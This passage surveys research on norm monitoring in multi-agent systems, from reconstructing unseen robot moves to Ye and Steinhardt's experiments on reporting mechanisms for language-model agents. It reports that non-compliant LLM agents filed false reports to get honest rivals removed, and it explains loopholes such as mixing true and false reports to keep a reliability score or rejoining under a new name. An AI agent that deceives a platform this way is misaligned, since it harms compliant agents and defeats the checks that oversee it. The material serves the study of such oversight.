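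In the second step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a for b. Robot 3 must therefore have entered a in the first step, so the monitor can identify the violation. Robot 2 never appears on camera, but the corridors from d lead only to a and e, and both were occupied at the start. Although the monitor cannot determine which way robot 2 went, it can infer that either move would have broken the norm.

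The case against robot 2 depends on assuming that every robot moves at every step. If robots could also wait, robot 2 might have stayed in d without violating the norm. If they can't, robot 2 had no lawful move, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the norm, and an institution that fined robot 2 automatically would be punishing it for someone else's mistake. Criado and Such point out that their monitor detects violations without deciding who is responsible, and that cases like this can reveal badly designed norms.

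Criado and Such compare two ways of reconstructing unseen moves. The full method lists every combination of moves that fits the observations and accepts only the moves that appear in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so they also developed an approximate method that considers each robot separately and runs in polynomial time.

They tested the approximate method in simulated buildings where robots moved at random. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected:

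| Corridors with cameras | Large buildings, cameras only | Large buildings, with reconstruction | Small buildings, cameras only | Small buildings, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 23 | 16 | 38 |
| 40% | 31 | 52 | 32 | 72 |
| 60% | 55 | 81 | 56 | 91 |
| 80% | 78 | 95 | 76 | 99 |

The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots, and the small ones had at most ten offices and five robots. The full method was fast enough to run in the small buildings, where it did about as well as the approximate one. In randomly generated systems with several obligations and prohibitions, the full method detected 18% more on average than the approximate one.

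Reconstruction works best when agents have few options. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, it raised detection from 51% to 98%. Where corridors connected every pair of offices, it raised detection only from 42% to 56%.

Missed observations also affect obligations and prohibitions differently. One sighting is enough to show that a robot broke a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation. But the monitor generally needs to know what every agent did to show that nobody fulfilled an obligation, because the required act may have happened out of sight. A hospital with few cameras can therefore catch robots in forbidden rooms more easily than it can prove that insulin never arrived.

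Like the weakened norms, reconstruction is designed to miss violations rather than accuse anyone wrongly. But it is guaranteed to avoid false accusations only if the monitor's observations and model of the building are accurate. If someone opens a new door between d and f, robot 2 has a lawful way out, but a monitor with the old map will still accuse it.

An institution can also choose what to monitor. *Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such) describes a monitor that selects which agents to watch. This selection significantly increased the number of violations it detected. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* (Criado) presents a monitor that decides which of its limited resources to deploy. It performed only slightly worse than optimal methods that are too slow to use in practice.

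### Paying agents to watch one another

Other agents are often better placed than any camera to see a violation. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes having them do the monitoring. It adapts scrip systems, in which an agent that wants some work done gives a token to a volunteer. In the norm-monitoring version, the agent that gives the token is one that wants to post something.

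The paper proves that in a large enough system, this arrangement detects every violation if agents break norms only by accident. If they break norms on purpose, the designer can use it to make the probability of a violation as small as they like. The institution pays nothing for this, so it doesn't need fines to fund it. The results cover only norms that forbid a single action or state, so they would not apply to a rule about a sequence of steps, such as the fish market's settlement procedure.

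Tokens give agents a reason to watch, but an agent may also want another agent punished for its own reasons. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when language-model agents report their competitors.

### Removal on a single report

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments, each with written norms adapted from real policies:

| Environment | What agents do | What earns reward |
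|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write posts advertising a product | Votes from 64 simulated users |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a randomly assigned opponent | Winning a vote of five simulated users |
| Fishing | Harvest from a shared lake | Fish caught |

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half of the agents were compliant and half were not. One type of non-compliant agent had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. The other three types were instructed to win at any cost, and two of them were also encouraged to misuse reports. Combining the four types with three environments gave twelve settings.

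Any agent could report another and give a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, one report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

This mechanism failed with the specially trained agents in the social media and chatbot environments, where it removed compliant agents almost as fast as non-compliant ones. The non-compliant agents filed many false reports against rivals, although their training did not involve reporting. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a different base model.

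In the fishing environment, the same type of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to selfish agents' incentives. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most when agents that overfish are removed, because they deplete everyone's stock. Self-interest can therefore produce accurate reports, as long as the reporter gains more from removing the guilty than the innocent.

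Incentives did not protect the lake from agents instructed to win by any means. They filed false reports indiscriminately, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Checking the reports

An obvious improvement is to check each report before acting on it. In the Checked mechanism, a small language model reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation. This helped in nearly every setting, but the platform has to check every report, and an agent whose report is rejected can file another.

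Backfire adds a penalty by removing any agent whose report fails the check. This deters floods of false reports, but an honest agent that makes one mistake is punished the same as a persistent liar. An honest agent may also be removed for a correct report if the small model wrongly rejects it.

### A reliability score for each agent

Ye and Steinhardt's other two mechanisms keep a record of how reliable each reporter has been. In RepVote, the score is:

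reliability = (2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. Each time an agent files a report, the platform adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused. When the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused agent. The platform then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero.

RepVote has a loophole that lets an agent keep its score at 2/3 forever by filing two accurate reports for every false one. EscRepVote closes it by giving each rejected report more weight than the one before. It replaces the number of rejected reports in the formula with 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + …), adding one term for each rejection.

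Suppose that a new agent files only false reports, and the check rejects them all. After the first rejection, its EscRepVote score is 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3. After the second, it is 2/(3 + 3 + 6) = 1/6. The table also shows how many reports with that score it would take to trigger the next check:

| Rejected reports so far | RepVote score | Reports needed | EscRepVote score | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
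| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

The difference is larger for an agent that mixes true and false reports. Out of 100 reports, such an agent could file 33 false ones under RepVote and still be able to trigger a check by itself at the end, but only 5 under EscRepVote. If each rejection counted triple without escalating, it could file 14.

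Escalation also hurts honest agents, because any reporter with a constant error rate, however low, eventually loses its influence. By its 120th report, an agent that is right 19 times out of 20 could no longer trigger a check on its own, and after 1,000 reports its score would be about 0.2. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would have to let old mistakes expire or give reliable agents some other way to recover.

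The score also depends on the small model's verdicts. If that model wrongly confirms a false report, an innocent agent is removed and the liar's score rises. A low score reduces how many of a liar's reports the model checks, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

### No design was best everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt highlight a comparison in which their best mechanism and the simplest one removed the same share of violators, but the best one removed compliant agents at half the rate.

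They also gave each mechanism a score for how well it separated violators from compliant agents over a whole simulation. A mechanism that removed agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. Across the twelve settings, the results were:

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on one report | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
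| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Backfire came first most often. It did especially well against agents instructed to misuse reports, because those agents filed so many false ones that they got themselves removed. But it did worse than random removal in the chatbot environment with the specially trained agents. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt reasonably recommend it to a designer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. It needed less checking than Checked in eight settings.

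Small differences between these scores mean little. The main results average eight runs per setting. When Ye and Steinhardt retested EscRepVote with four runs per setting to try other penalty sizes, it scored 3.40 with the specially trained advertisers instead of 2.76.

### Who counts as a violator

To score the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which agents had actually broken a norm. An agent counted as a violator if the model found a clear violation in any round.

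Ye and Steinhardt compared these labels with those of a costlier judge, GPT-5.4. The labels matched for 89% of agents in the social media environment, 81% in the chatbot environment and 82% in the fishing environment. In most disagreements, only GPT-5.4 labeled the agent a violator, so they describe their violation rates as conservative.

The missed violations also affect the count of wrongful removals. In the fishing sample, the cheaper judge cleared 218 agents, but the costlier one classified 81 of them (37%) as violators. If the costlier judge was right, some removals counted as wrongful were deserved, and some "false" reports were true. The share was 28% for chatbots and 13% for social media, so the finding that compliant agents suffered from false reports is most reliable for social media.

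The agreement figures don't cover the much smaller model that checked reports during the simulations. The judge had access to each agent's written reasoning, but the smaller model was given only the agents' actions, as a real platform probably would be. It therefore could not distinguish an agent that published a post by mistake from one that published the same post to deceive. In Alechina and colleagues' terms, it is an imperfect monitor for any norm that depends on intent.

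### What a score cannot prevent

Reliability scores depend on agents keeping their identities. No agents joined during these simulations, but in an open system, an agent with a score of 1/6 could leave and return under a new name with a score of 2/3. A lower starting score would discourage this but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to report anything.

The agents in the experiment saw only a list of removed agents and never learned what happened to their reports. EscRepVote therefore probably worked more by ignoring unreliable reporters than by deterring them. Telling agents their scores might deter some false reports, but it would also help a careful liar stay just above the threshold.

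Ye and Steinhardt suggest extensions including compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents and milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, which would make a wrongful verdict less harmful. They also suggest taking competition into account, since a report against a direct rival may be less likely to be true. This would suit the advertisers' case, but the platform would need to know how each reporter benefits. However, the specially trained agents on the lake were competing for the same fish, and their reports were mostly accurate.
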